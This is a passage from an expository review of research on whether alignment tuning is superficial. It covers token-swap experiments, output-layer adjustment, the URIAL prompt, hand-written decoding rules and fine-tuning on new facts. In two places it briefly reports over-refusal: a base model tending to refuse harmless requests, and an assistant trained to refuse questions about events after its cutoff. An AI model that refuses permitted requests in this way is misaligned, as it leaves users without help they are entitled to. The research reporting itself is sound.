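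Suppose only two tokens are plausible, "So" and "But". The base model gives them 60% and 40%, and the tuned model gives them 40% and 60%. The average is 50% each, and the divergence is about 0.02. If the base model gives them 90% and 10% and the tuned model reverses this, the divergence is about 0.37. The most likely token changes in both cases, so Lin and colleagues' method would call both marginal, whereas the divergence distinguishes the near tie from the larger change.

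Meng and colleagues first measured how often each RLVR-trained model diverged from its base model on answers the trained model had written to AIME problems. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. They found a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B and in Mistral-Small-24B, a model from another company. Their measure misses small differences because it uses only the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of each distribution. For example, the divergence is zero if one model gives a token a 75% probability and the other gives it 95%. The shifts were still sparse when they repeated the measurement on estimates of the full distributions.

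This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier study, because the base model is again following text it did not write. The swapping experiment removes much of that guidance by having the base model write the answer. At each position, a program computes the divergence between the two models. If it is below a threshold, the base model chooses the next token; if it is above, the RLVR-trained model does. The program then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. With a threshold of 0.03, the base model would choose the token at the near tie between "So" and "But", and the RLVR-trained model would choose it at the sharp reversal.

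Meng and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. The RLVR-trained model wrote the answer, and the base model chose the token wherever their predictions diverged. The table gives the number of tokens changed per answer, excluding cases where both models picked the same token. Each score is averaged over 32 answers per problem.

| Exam | RLVR version | Who writes most of the answer | Tokens changed | Score with no swaps | Score with swaps |
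|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base model | 38 (3.86%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | RLVR model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | RLVR model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base model | 13 (1.53%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | RLVR model | 31 (4.73%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
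| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base model | 230 (6.47%) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | RLVR model | 181 (9.89%) | 32% | under 4.5% |

In the first row, the base model writes about 96% of an answer and the SimpleRL model changes 38 tokens. Those changes raise the score on the 2024 exam from 8% to over 25%, about what the SimpleRL model scores by itself. Conversely, using 29 of the base model's tokens in the SimpleRL model's answer lowers its score to the base model's level.

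Meng and colleagues limited the number of swaps, then had the base model finish the answer alone. The score tended to rise gradually as they raised the limit, and even the first few swaps helped. This suggests that the improvement comes from many small choices throughout the answer rather than one trick at the start. It also shows that the base model can continue usefully after a swap, since it wrote everything that followed.

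### What the swaps say about the hypothesis

These results count against the simplest version of the style view. If changing 4% of tokens triples a mathematics score, a small share of changed tokens can still matter a great deal. Lin and colleagues found that 5% to 7% of tokens shifted, but we can't tell from that percentage alone whether the shifts were superficial or decisive.

The results fit much better with the view that post-training brings out ability the base model already has. The tokens at positions with high divergence were mostly function words, reasoning-related terms and some fragments of equations, while numerals and operators dominated the positions with low divergence. The base model therefore seems to have done most of the arithmetic. The RLVR-trained model mainly influenced the direction of the reasoning, rather than improving the score by supplying the hard parts of each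 calculation. Muennighoff and colleagues had found something similar on a smaller scale when they inserted the word "Wait" and a model corrected its own mistake.

A word's identity is a poor guide to its importance. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens where the two models diverged sharply, yet in most of its appearances they hardly differed. In the reverse experiment, Meng and colleagues found that the base model's tokens were mostly sensible and might seem interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, but swapping them in still made the solution go wrong. A researcher who sorted these tokens by appearance would classify many of them as style, even though they affected whether the answer was right.

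At positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1, Meng and colleagues also checked whether RLVR had introduced new tokens or promoted ones the base model already ranked highly. The trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, both models had the same most likely token, and training had raised or lowered its probability. The base model had given the trained model's most likely token a probability below 1% at about 5% of these positions for DAPO and almost none for SimpleRL.

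Meng and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly selects among tokens the base model already gave a reasonable probability and rarely promotes unlikely ones. They add that these rare promotions may still matter, since the stronger method makes more of them. An answer in the DAPO experiment on the 2024 exam contained 280 changed tokens. As a rough calculation, if the base model gave 5% of them such a low probability, that would be 14 per answer, and the chance of it picking all 14 unaided is effectively zero. The base model might still solve the problem another way, and how often it does so over many attempts is a separate question about what RLVR adds.

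The 38 swapped tokens are different for every problem, and finding them requires running the trained model alongside the base model at every position, so they don't contain everything SimpleRL learned. Someone with only the base model wouldn't know which tokens to swap or what to replace them with. The experiment shows where training changes an answer, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues' program lengths measure how much information it takes to produce those changes on any problem in a task.

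The reverse swaps are weaker evidence than the forward ones because frequent switching between models might itself spoil a long proof. On the 2025 exam, the reverse mixture of SimpleRL and base tokens scored under 4%, lower than the base model alone, so some of the damage probably came from the mixing. The forward result doesn't have this problem because mixing would tend to lower the score, and the score rose. On the same exam, the forward mixture scored over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's 12.7%, but that gap is less than half a problem on a 30-problem exam and may mean nothing.

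Meng and colleagues also tried to use this finding to improve training. They retrained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with extra weight on the tokens whose distributions were changing most. Its average over three mathematics tests rose from 42.5% to 45.1%. But putting the extra weight on the tokens that were changing least raised the average almost as much, to 44.9%. This gives little support to the idea that developers can improve training by concentrating on the few tokens that diverge.

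### SFT moves more tokens than RLVR

To test whether all fine-tuning produces this sparse pattern, Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B by SFT on 42,000 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 and measured the divergence in the same way. SFT shifted far more positions than DAPO did. The shifts were largest near the start of the answer, as with RLVR, but remained large throughout. The new first choices were also more often outside the base model's top three, and more often tokens that the base model had given a low probability.

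Meng and colleagues also found that SFT changed a model's weights more than reinforcement learning did when both methods used the same amount of data and the same number of training steps. For the 32-billion-weight model, the total change relative to the size of the weights was 0.0035 after SFT and 0.0014 after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it was 0.0094 after SFT and 0.0014 after reinforcement learning.

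The two methods learn from different text, which probably explains much of this. RLVR can reinforce only what the model already produces at least occasionally, whereas SFT also trains the model on phrases it would never have used.

These results are awkward for the hypothesis because the clearest case of tuning that changes little comes from RLVR, which Zhou and colleagues did not have in mind, while SFT, the method they used, changed a great deal in this experiment. But Lin and colleagues found few shifted tokens in Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were also trained with SFT. The two studies used different measures, so their percentages aren't comparable, but the training data also differed. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct were trained to chat, while Meng and colleagues' model was trained to reason at length like R1. How much SFT changes evidently depends on the content of the examples.

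More shifted tokens don't necessarily mean more new ability. A model that picks up another model's phrasing will shift at many positions without learning any mathematics. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models picked up ChatGPT's style in almost exactly this way.

### What the output layer can capture

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from substance differently, by looking at which part of the model has to change. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by restyling its tokens, without changing how it works out the relations between them.

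Most of a language model consists of layers that turn the text so far into a long list of numbers, h. The output layer then multiplies h by a table of weights, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score for every possible next token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues froze everything before the output layer and trained only an adjustment to it, ΔW, so that the scores became:

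scores = (W + ΔW) × h

They trained ΔW to make the base model's probabilities match those of the tuned model on the same text. They didn't train it on new example answers because those could have added knowledge that didn't come from tuning. The adjusted layer can learn, for example, to make the model write "To" where h would otherwise have led to a heading. It can't change h, so it can't alter how the model combines the numbers in a word problem.

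They then compared three versions of Llama 2: the base model, the base model with the new output layer, and Meta's chat version. GSM8K is the set of school word problems from earlier experiments, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and its score is the share of replies that were harmful. ToxiGen tests for toxic statements about groups of people. Lower scores are better on both AdvBench and ToxiGen.

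| Model size | Test | Base model | New output layer only | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | AdvBench, harmful replies | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | ToxiGen, toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7B | TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 7B | GSM8K | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13B | AdvBench, harmful replies | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 13B | ToxiGen, toxicity score | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 13B | TruthfulQA | 23% | 55% | 71% |
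| 13B | GSM8K | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |

The new output layer was enough to remove all harmful and toxic replies on these tests. The model didn't achieve this by refusing every request, since it also answered more mathematics problems correctly than before. It recovered a little over half of the chat version's improvement in mathematics. On TruthfulQA, it recovered nearly all of the improvement at 7 billion weights and two-thirds at 13 billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that superficial knowledge makes up a large part of alignment but not all of it.

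Tuning the same base models on the *LIMA* examples did not have this effect on safety. The 7B model's share of harmful replies rose from 66% to 84%, and its GSM8K score reached only 5.8%. So a behaviour that is shallow in Chen and colleagues' sense can still be missing after training on a thousand good replies if too few of them demonstrate it.

Chen and colleagues also trained a variant that can be moved between models of different sizes because it uses the base model's scores for its most likely tokens instead of h. They learned the adjustment from the 7B chat version and applied it to the 13B base model. The share of harmful replies fell to zero, and the GSM8K score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%. A table of adjustments from a smaller model seems unlikely to have added any mathematical knowledge to the larger one, so most of the GSM8K gain probably came from getting the larger model to write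 out its steps.

In one of their examples, restyling corrects the base model's method but doesn't produce the right answer. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model opens with a heading, adds the three prices without multiplying by the number of dozens, and gets $203. With the new output layer, it begins "To find the total cost" and works through the items in order. It correctly gets $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894. The chat version gets the right total, $694.

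The frozen layers did the multiplication correctly once the model had written a better opening. Each new token becomes part of the text that these layers process next, so a change of style can alter the reasoning that follows. But the final mistake remained even when Chen and colleagues gave the base model the chat version's own answer up to the total. The base model's first choice for the next digit was still 8, where the chat version wrote 6. A tally of shifted tokens would count that digit the same as the "To" at the beginning, although the digit is a matter of arithmetic, not style.

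They also measured how closely the new output layer matched the chat version at each position. The base model and the chat version differed most over about the first ten tokens, where the new layer removed nearly all of the difference. Some of the difference remained later in the answer. This supports Lin and colleagues' claim that the large early shifts are mostly restyling. It also suggests that the fewer shifts later on may include much of what restyling can't explain.

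### Whether knowledge has to be easy to read off

On this definition, anything that the output layer can't capture counts as deeper knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that this boundary is arbitrary. The output layer can only take weighted sums of the numbers in h, so it can extract only information that is encoded linearly. A model may contain everything a task needs in some other form.

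Suppose two of the numbers in h are each either 0 or 1, and the correct next token is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1 and "no" otherwise. The two numbers are enough to determine the answer, but no choice of weights for them will give the right token the higher score in all four cases. If the output layer fails on this task, that means the answer needs one more step of processing, not that the model lacks the knowledge.

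Vergara-Browne and colleagues regard the output-layer test as closely related to probing. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal numbers to find out whether the model represents something, such as the grammar of a sentence. Researchers have argued about how to interpret a failed probe, because the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see the same ambiguity in the output-layer test.

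They also tried the method on the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 with GSM8K. Training only the output layer gave neither short programs nor high scores, and their other programs did much better. This is a practical argument against using output-layer training as a test of superficiality. The output layer has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, so storing a change to it takes a lot of space. If a short prompt can raise the score further, the poor result from training the output layer doesn't show that the model lacked the ability.

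The objection has a limit, because information can be present in a model without being easy to extract. Vergara-Browne and colleagues themselves note a theoretical result that a transformer's internal numbers preserve all the information in its input. A word problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so by that standard the answer is "present" in any model that has processed the question, even one with random weights. A useful definition must therefore limit the work needed to extract the information. Chen and colleagues limit the kind of operation used, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues limit the length of the program. The second limit is more flexible because it allows a change anywhere in the model or its prompt, but it does not show whether tuning altered the model's internal processing.

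The output-layer test is therefore more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. If adjusting the last step is enough to reproduce the chat version's refusals, the base model's earlier layers must already distinguish the harmful requests in the test from the harmless ones. This conclusion holds whichever definition one uses. The gap of nine or ten points in mathematics is harder to interpret. Tuning may have improved the model's arithmetic, or the base model may already have been able to do the arithmetic, but adjusting a single linear layer wasn't enough for the model to show it.

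## Whether a prompt alone can turn a base model into an assistant

Steering a base model with a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, is another way to find out what the model can already do, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Anything a prompted base model can do must come from its earlier training or from the prompt, and a prompt of a few hundred words can't hold much knowledge. So if a short, fixed prompt makes a base model answer a wide range of questions as well as its tuned version does, the base model must already have had the knowledge and skill to answer them.

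Failure tells us less. The model may lack the ability, or the prompt may be a poor one.

### URIAL's three examples

Lin and colleagues had found that a base model could continue an answer fluently once given a suitable opening. They then wrote a prompt to supply the rest of an assistant's manner, and called the method URIAL, for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". The prompt starts with general instructions adapted from those Meta wrote for the chat version of Llama 2. They describe an assistant that is helpful, respectful and honest, gives well-structured answers in an engaging tone, and may refuse controversial requests. Three sample questions with answers follow, asking for common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The same 1,011-token (671-word)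 prompt goes in front of every new question.

"Restyled" refers to the answers. A plain reply to the energy question might just list solar, wind and so on. URIAL's reply opens with a greeting and a sentence that addresses the question. It then gives a numbered list of topics, each followed by a colon and an explanation, and closes with a short summary and an invitation to ask more. The detective answer has the same structure and adds a reminder to obey the law. The reply about torture expresses sympathy, declines to help and suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft.

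Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on the same 1,000 instructions they had used to compare token distributions. GPT-4 scored the answers to ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. ChatGPT scored the answers to harmful or hostile requests for safety. The table gives some of the results for Llama 2 7B, with the average of all six scores in the last column.

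| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Factuality | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, bare question-and-answer template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Base model, similar examples found for each question | 3.98 | 4.00 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Chat version | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

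With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than tuning. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, against 4.44 for its tuned version, and Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 against 4.67. GPT-4 scored about 4.8. Mistral scored almost the same, 4.64, with a different set of three examples, so the choice of examples doesn't seem to have mattered much.

Safety accounts for about nine-tenths of the gap between URIAL and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Adding five more examples to URIAL's prompt raised the safety score from 4.29 to 4.97 but slightly lowered every other score. Safety also accounts for more than half of URIAL's lead over the prompts that used similar examples, which Lin and colleagues drew from a collection of 800,000. URIAL's own prompt includes a model refusal and an instruction to avoid harmful content. The base model evidently had enough knowledge to recognise most harmful requests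 once the prompt showed how to respond to them.

These scores are weaker evidence about knowledge, because clarity, depth and engagement are largely matters of presentation, and the sample answers demonstrate the kind of presentation that scores well. Gudibande and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 could give high ratings to confident answers even when their content was poor. Lin and colleagues also had people compare answers to 100 of the instructions. They preferred Mistral with URIAL 20.0% of the time and its tuned version 8.9%, and called the rest ties, but style can mislead people too. Coding and mathematics are the subjects in which style does least to hide a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the open models were weak at both, with or without URIAL, and that tuning may still be necessary for them.

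### Comparing the answers themselves

Another approach is to check, without ratings, whether a prompted base model gives the same answers as the tuned model. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) did this for Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from the *LIMA* data, such as how to improve one's time management.

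They measured the overlap in vocabulary. A program removes common words like "the", reduces the others to their stems, and divides the number of stems that two answers share by the number that appear in either:

similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, the answers "The smallest breed is the Chihuahua" and "Chihuahuas are the smallest dogs" share two of their four distinct stems, "smallest" and "chihuahua", so their similarity is 0.5.

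A tuned model's answers to the same question vary, so Lake and colleagues used the similarity between them as the target for the base model. On the controversial questions, two answers from the chat version of Llama 2 had an average similarity of 0.36. The base model wrote five answers to each question, and the table gives the similarity between the closest of these and an answer from the chat version.

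| What the base model's prompt contained | Similarity of the closest answer |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.11 |
| URIAL | 0.24 |
| URIAL's questions, with the chat version's answers | 0.26 |
| Three similar questions, with the chat version's answers | 0.27 |
| URIAL's questions, the chat version's answers, and hints | 0.31 |

On the open-ended questions, the prompt with hints reached 0.33, against a target of 0.34. Lake and colleagues conclude that the base model can reproduce the tuned model's behaviour without fine-tuning, and present this as further evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

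The hints are a problem because they give the base model much of the content of the chat version's answer. GPT-4 writes each hint by summarising the chat version's answer to the same question, and the summary goes into the base model's prompt. For the renewable energy question, the summary lists solar, wind, hydroelectric and geothermal energy, biomass, hydrogen fuel cells, tidal and wave energy, biofuels and green gas. A base model that reads this can reproduce most of the chat version's list, whether or not it would have included green gas without the hint. If tuning had taught the chat version a new fact, the hint could pass that fact to the base model, and the two answers would still match. The experiment with hints therefore shows that the base model can expand an outline into an assistant's answer, but not that it could have produced the outline.

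The results without hints don't have this problem. Examples alone raised the similarity on controversial questions from 0.11 to 0.27, most of the way to 0.36. But the comparison favors the base model, because it compares the best of five answers with an average. With hints, the base model's best answer scored 0.31, but its average answer scored 0.25. Vocabulary is also a loose measure of content, since two answers can use nearly the same words and reach opposite conclusions. And Lake and colleagues left out coding questions, which tend to have narrow solutions, so the study doesn't cover the tasks where Lin and colleagues expected prompting to struggle.

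The other finding supports the hypothesis without relying on hints. When asked a controversial question several times, the base model usually answered yes or no, and its answer could change between attempts. The chat version more often gave both sides in a single reply. When the base model's answer included material that the chat version left out, GPT-4 usually rated the base model's answer as unhelpful. Tuning seems to have combined the useful parts of many possible answers into one longer answer, and there was little sign that it suppressed anything valuable.

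### Better-tuned opponents

How well URIAL does against a tuned model also depends on how well the developer tuned that model. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks whether Facebook's parent corporation had changed its name. Mistral with URIAL correctly answers that it became Meta in 2021, while Mistral's own tuned version denies any change. They suggest that fine-tuning had made the model forget. One answer can't establish that, but a tuned model that makes such mistakes is a weak baseline.

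Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more base models, including GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI gave them access to. They used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. Only 8% of Lin and colleagues' test questions had come from MT-Bench.

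| Model | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Mistral 7B, v0.2 | 6.27 | 7.64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The prompt nearly matches tuning only on the two models for which Lin and colleagues had found that prompting did better. From one version of Mistral to the next, the tuned model gained 0.79 points and the prompted one lost 0.40, so better tuning accounts for most of the wider gap. These scores don't show whether the better tuning taught the model more or made better use of what it already knew.

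The table also suggests that URIAL is an unreliable measure of what a base model learned in pretraining. With the same prompt, Llama 3 70B scored lower than Llama 2 70B, and the base version of GPT-4 scored lower than a 7-billion-weight Mistral. The newer or larger models are unlikely to have learned less in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the most effective examples vary from one base model to another, and nobody had chosen URIAL's examples with the newer models in mind.

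Follow-up questions caused much of the shortfall. Llama 3 70B scored 7.71 on opening questions but only 5.09 on follow-ups, probably because all of URIAL's examples end after one reply. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead kept URIAL's single exchanges and added three two-part examples from another dataset under a separate heading, the score rose to 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. The *LIMA* model improved similarly after training on 30 dialogues.

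The results by subject partly support Lin and colleagues' concession. With URIAL, Llama 3.1 8B came close to its tuned version in the humanities (9.00 against 9.80) but scored only half as high in mathematics (3.25 against 6.50). GPT-4's base model showed the opposite pattern, scoring within a point of the tuned version in mathematics but more than three points below it in writing and the humanities. Each category has only ten questions, but such a large gap in writing seems more likely to come from a poorly suited prompt than from a lack of knowledge.

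### More examples, and fewer

Some of URIAL's success came from how tokens were chosen rather than from the prompt. A program generating text picks a token from the model's distribution at each step. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one. Lin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 and a penalty on repeated tokens. With similar settings and no examples, Zhao and colleagues found that the Mistral v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on opening questions, against 7.00 with URIAL. At high temperatures the base model did much worse, while the tuned version did about equally well at every setting. Tuning had apparently made poor tokens so improbable that random sampling rarely picked them.

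Examples mattered far more on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compared the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The same base model won 2.9% of these comparisons with no examples, 12.0% with one and 14.9% with ten. The examples came from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality exchanges written with GPT-4 Turbo's help. Adding more than ten made little difference. On MT-Bench, scores on opening questions levelled off between 10 and 30 examples, even though Llama 3.1 8B had room for more than 200 in its prompt. Scores on follow-up questions fell as the number of examples grew.

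Choosing the examples carefully worked better than simply adding more. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example for URIAL, kept the one that gave the best MT-Bench score, then looked for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on opening questions from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. They selected the examples using the same questions as the final test, which inflates the result, but the win rate on AlpacaEval also rose slightly, from 7.3% to 8.2%. So the choice of examples accounted for at least some of the gap between URIAL and the tuned version on opening questions.

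They also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same data. On opening questions, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B took at least 2,000 examples to match a prompt with 20 to 30 SkillMix examples. This strongly supports the small-data claim for opening questions. On follow-ups, however, fine-tuning on single exchanges improved both models, while putting single exchanges in the prompt made them worse. The prompted models seem to have copied the form of the examples too literally, while the tuned models learned something more general. A fixed prompt is therefore not a perfect substitute for tuning, even when both use the same examples.

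Finally, Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of URIAL's examples separately. With only the answers, Mistral scored 6.94, almost the same as with the complete examples (6.99). With only the questions, it scored 5.90, worse than with no examples. Pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score further, to 5.04. So the base model needed a sample of what good answers look like, but not a demonstration of how answers relate to questions.

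### Three rules instead of training

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found the same thing when they changed the weights. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the *LIMA* replies without the prompts, so nothing in the training data linked replies to requests. The model still followed requests. A language model judged its answers better than those of a model tuned on the complete *LIMA* examples 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equal. The untuned model won 2.4% of the time against the same fully tuned model.

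Training on replies alone probably works because the base model could already match replies to requests. Hewitt and colleagues gave it a request and two good replies, one of which belonged to a different request. It assigned a higher probability to the right reply 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model did (77.4%). Without tuning, though, some other continuation, such as a further question, could be more probable than either reply. Training on replies alone makes good replies in general more probable, and the model already tends to favor the ones that fit the request.

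A base model can learn to answer questions even without being tuned on good replies. Hewitt and colleagues tuned the same base model on 571 poems, each paired with a request for a poem of that title. When asked how the American states got their names, the model answered in ordinary prose. It won 22.9% of comparisons with the *LIMA*-tuned model. A version tuned on school word problems won 23.7%, but one tuned on chess games won only 2.1%, because it answered almost everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues warn developers that a model tuned for one narrow job may act as a general chatbot when asked for something else, and needs safety testing for that wider use.

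They then did without training altogether and wrote three rules by hand. The rules give each possible next token w a score r, which depends on the text so far, x, and the score adjusts the base model's probability:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) × e^r(w, x)

1. The score of the token that ends the reply starts at 0 and rises steadily, by 15 points over 250 tokens. After 100 tokens its score is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times more likely relative to a token that the rules leave alone.
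2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score everywhere. "Should" gets −6 and "I" gets −5, because the base model tended to use such words to refuse harmless requests. List markers, line breaks and the exclamation mark get +1.
3. Any token that has already appeared in the reply gets −1.5, which cuts its relative probability to about a fifth.

With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons with the *LIMA*-tuned model, about as many as the best of the narrowly tuned models. Dropping the first rule cut this to 10.4%, and dropping either of the others cut it to between 14% and 17%. The first rule's importance fits Lambert's example of the base model that named the president correctly and then kept writing. The third rule has much the same effect as the repetition penalty that Lin and colleagues applied to their "untuned" models.

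None of the rules depends on what the user asked or contains a fact about the world. A change this simple can't have taught the model to answer questions about geography or kickball, so the rules' success is some of the clearest evidence that base models already have the ability to follow instructions. It is also better evidence than a count of shifted tokens, which doesn't measure how complicated the change is. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. Their rules show that the change needed for basic instruction following, at least, is simple.

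But the model with rules follows instructions only at a basic level. It lost about three-quarters of its comparisons to a small model tuned on a thousand examples, which is itself well short of a commercial assistant. Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the three sample answers they print to be really good. The result is also weak evidence about whether the capability claim holds for harder skills, because the comparison measured general helpfulness rather than whether the model could, for example, write a working program.

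### Instruction data in the base model

All of these experiments assume that the base model was not already trained to act as an assistant. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, and that their results would be less surprising if the models had seen such data. They could not rule this out for Llama 2, so they repeated most of the experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, a weaker model whose developers had not intentionally included any. The results were similar. When tuned only on replies, OLMo won 43.7% of comparisons with its *LIMA*-tuned version. When tuned only on poems, it won 21.9%, and the base model won 4.7%. The researchers tested the three rules only on Llama 2.

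So these effects don't require deliberate instruction data. OLMo's training data must have included plenty of questions and answers from ordinary web pages, but that is consistent with the hypothesis, under which a base model learns from such text.

The most recent base models are harder to interpret. Olmo 3, released in 2025, had instruction data in its mid-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had short programs for school word problems that worked on checkpoints from before mid-training, so the instruction data can't explain that success. But solving word problems is a much narrower task than being an assistant.

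Success with a prompt would mean much less for a model like *K2-Horizon*'s, which saw SFT-style data during pretraining and the finished assistant's own chat format during mid-training. A short prompt might work only because the model had already trained on many examples of the behaviour. A direct test would give URIAL's prompt to checkpoints of one model from before and after mid-training. If the prompt worked equally well on both, the ability would come from ordinary pretraining. If it worked only on the later one, the model would have learned to be an assistant from instruction data during mid-training, a stage that developers no longer call tuning.

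## Whether fine-tuning can add new facts

Prompting can bring out facts a base model already has, but it can't show whether more training would add new ones. To test the knowledge claim, that alignment adds almost no facts, we need to decide what counts as a model having a fact.

In 2023, Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was the most streamed song on Spotify. A model has stored this fact if it can reproduce it under favourable conditions, such as when completing an article about that year's charts that is cut off just before her name. It can recall the fact if it correctly answers a direct question about which artist had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. It can use the fact if it can name that artist's father, which requires identifying Miley Cyrus and then Billy Ray Cyrus. A wrong answer to the direct question doesn't show whether the model never stored the fact or stored it but couldn't recall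 it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the gap between storage and recall on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model passed the storage test if it usually supplied the missing fact when given the article's text up to that point. To pass the recall test, it had to answer four questions without the article, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning cut the failures to 11% or 12%.

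Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counted as stored after one success but as recalled only after four. Both models are also fully trained assistants, so the test can't show at which stage of training they learned the facts. But if models store many facts that they can't readily recall, a tuned model could answer more factual questions than its base model without having learned any new facts.

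### A hundred events after the cutoff

To test whether fine-tuning can add new facts, Raghavendra and colleagues built Facts100, a test based on 100 events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ended. Each event has a direct question and a two-step question. For "Flowers" topping the Spotify chart, the direct question is which artist recorded it, and the two-step question is who that artist's father is.

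They compared the base model with a version trained on 2,700 older questions, whose answers recalled the relevant event and then worked through the steps. That training contained no news from after the cutoff. They then gave both models the post-cutoff events, either by fine-tuning or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 100.

| How the model got the events | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Reasoning-trained, direct | Reasoning-trained, two-step |
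|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| Three passes over the events as plain text | 35 | 16 | 34 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| Event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |
| Fine-tuning, and event in the prompt | 100 | 51 | 100 | 71 |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a model first trained to reason is better at learning new facts and at using them. Their evidence is much stronger for using facts than for learning them. The direct scores after fine-tuning are weak evidence of learning, because the models had trained on those same questions with their answers. The reasoning-trained model also scored much higher than the base model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its direct score by 49 points and the base model's by 57, so there is no sign that it learned more facts.

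When the event is in the prompt, the model only has to read the fact, so the score measures how well it uses a fact it has been given. The base model answered only 49 direct questions correctly this way, fewer than the 65 it answered from memory after fine-tuning. Reading a fact should be easier than remembering it, so the base model must have been bad at answering the questions. Fine-tuning on the events therefore taught it to answer questions as well as teaching it the facts.

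After fine-tuning, the base model answered 51 two-step questions with the event in the prompt and 37 without it. The reasoning-trained model answered 71 and 55. Each model therefore answered about three-quarters as many questions from memory as it did when it could read about the event. This suggests that the two models had stored a similar share of the events and that the reasoning-trained model was better at using them.

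Facts100 shows that fine-tuning added some facts. The base model's score tripled on the two-step questions, which weren't in the training data. But with only 100 questions, a score near 50 has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the larger differences are probably real but the three-quarters figure is rough.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tried to teach the events to Meta's assistant version of Llama 3 8B, but gave up because its alignment had trained it to refuse questions about anything after its cutoff. When they trained it more aggressively, for example with larger weight updates, its behaviour got worse. So alignment can determine whether a model will use a new fact in its answers.

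### From repeating a fact to using it

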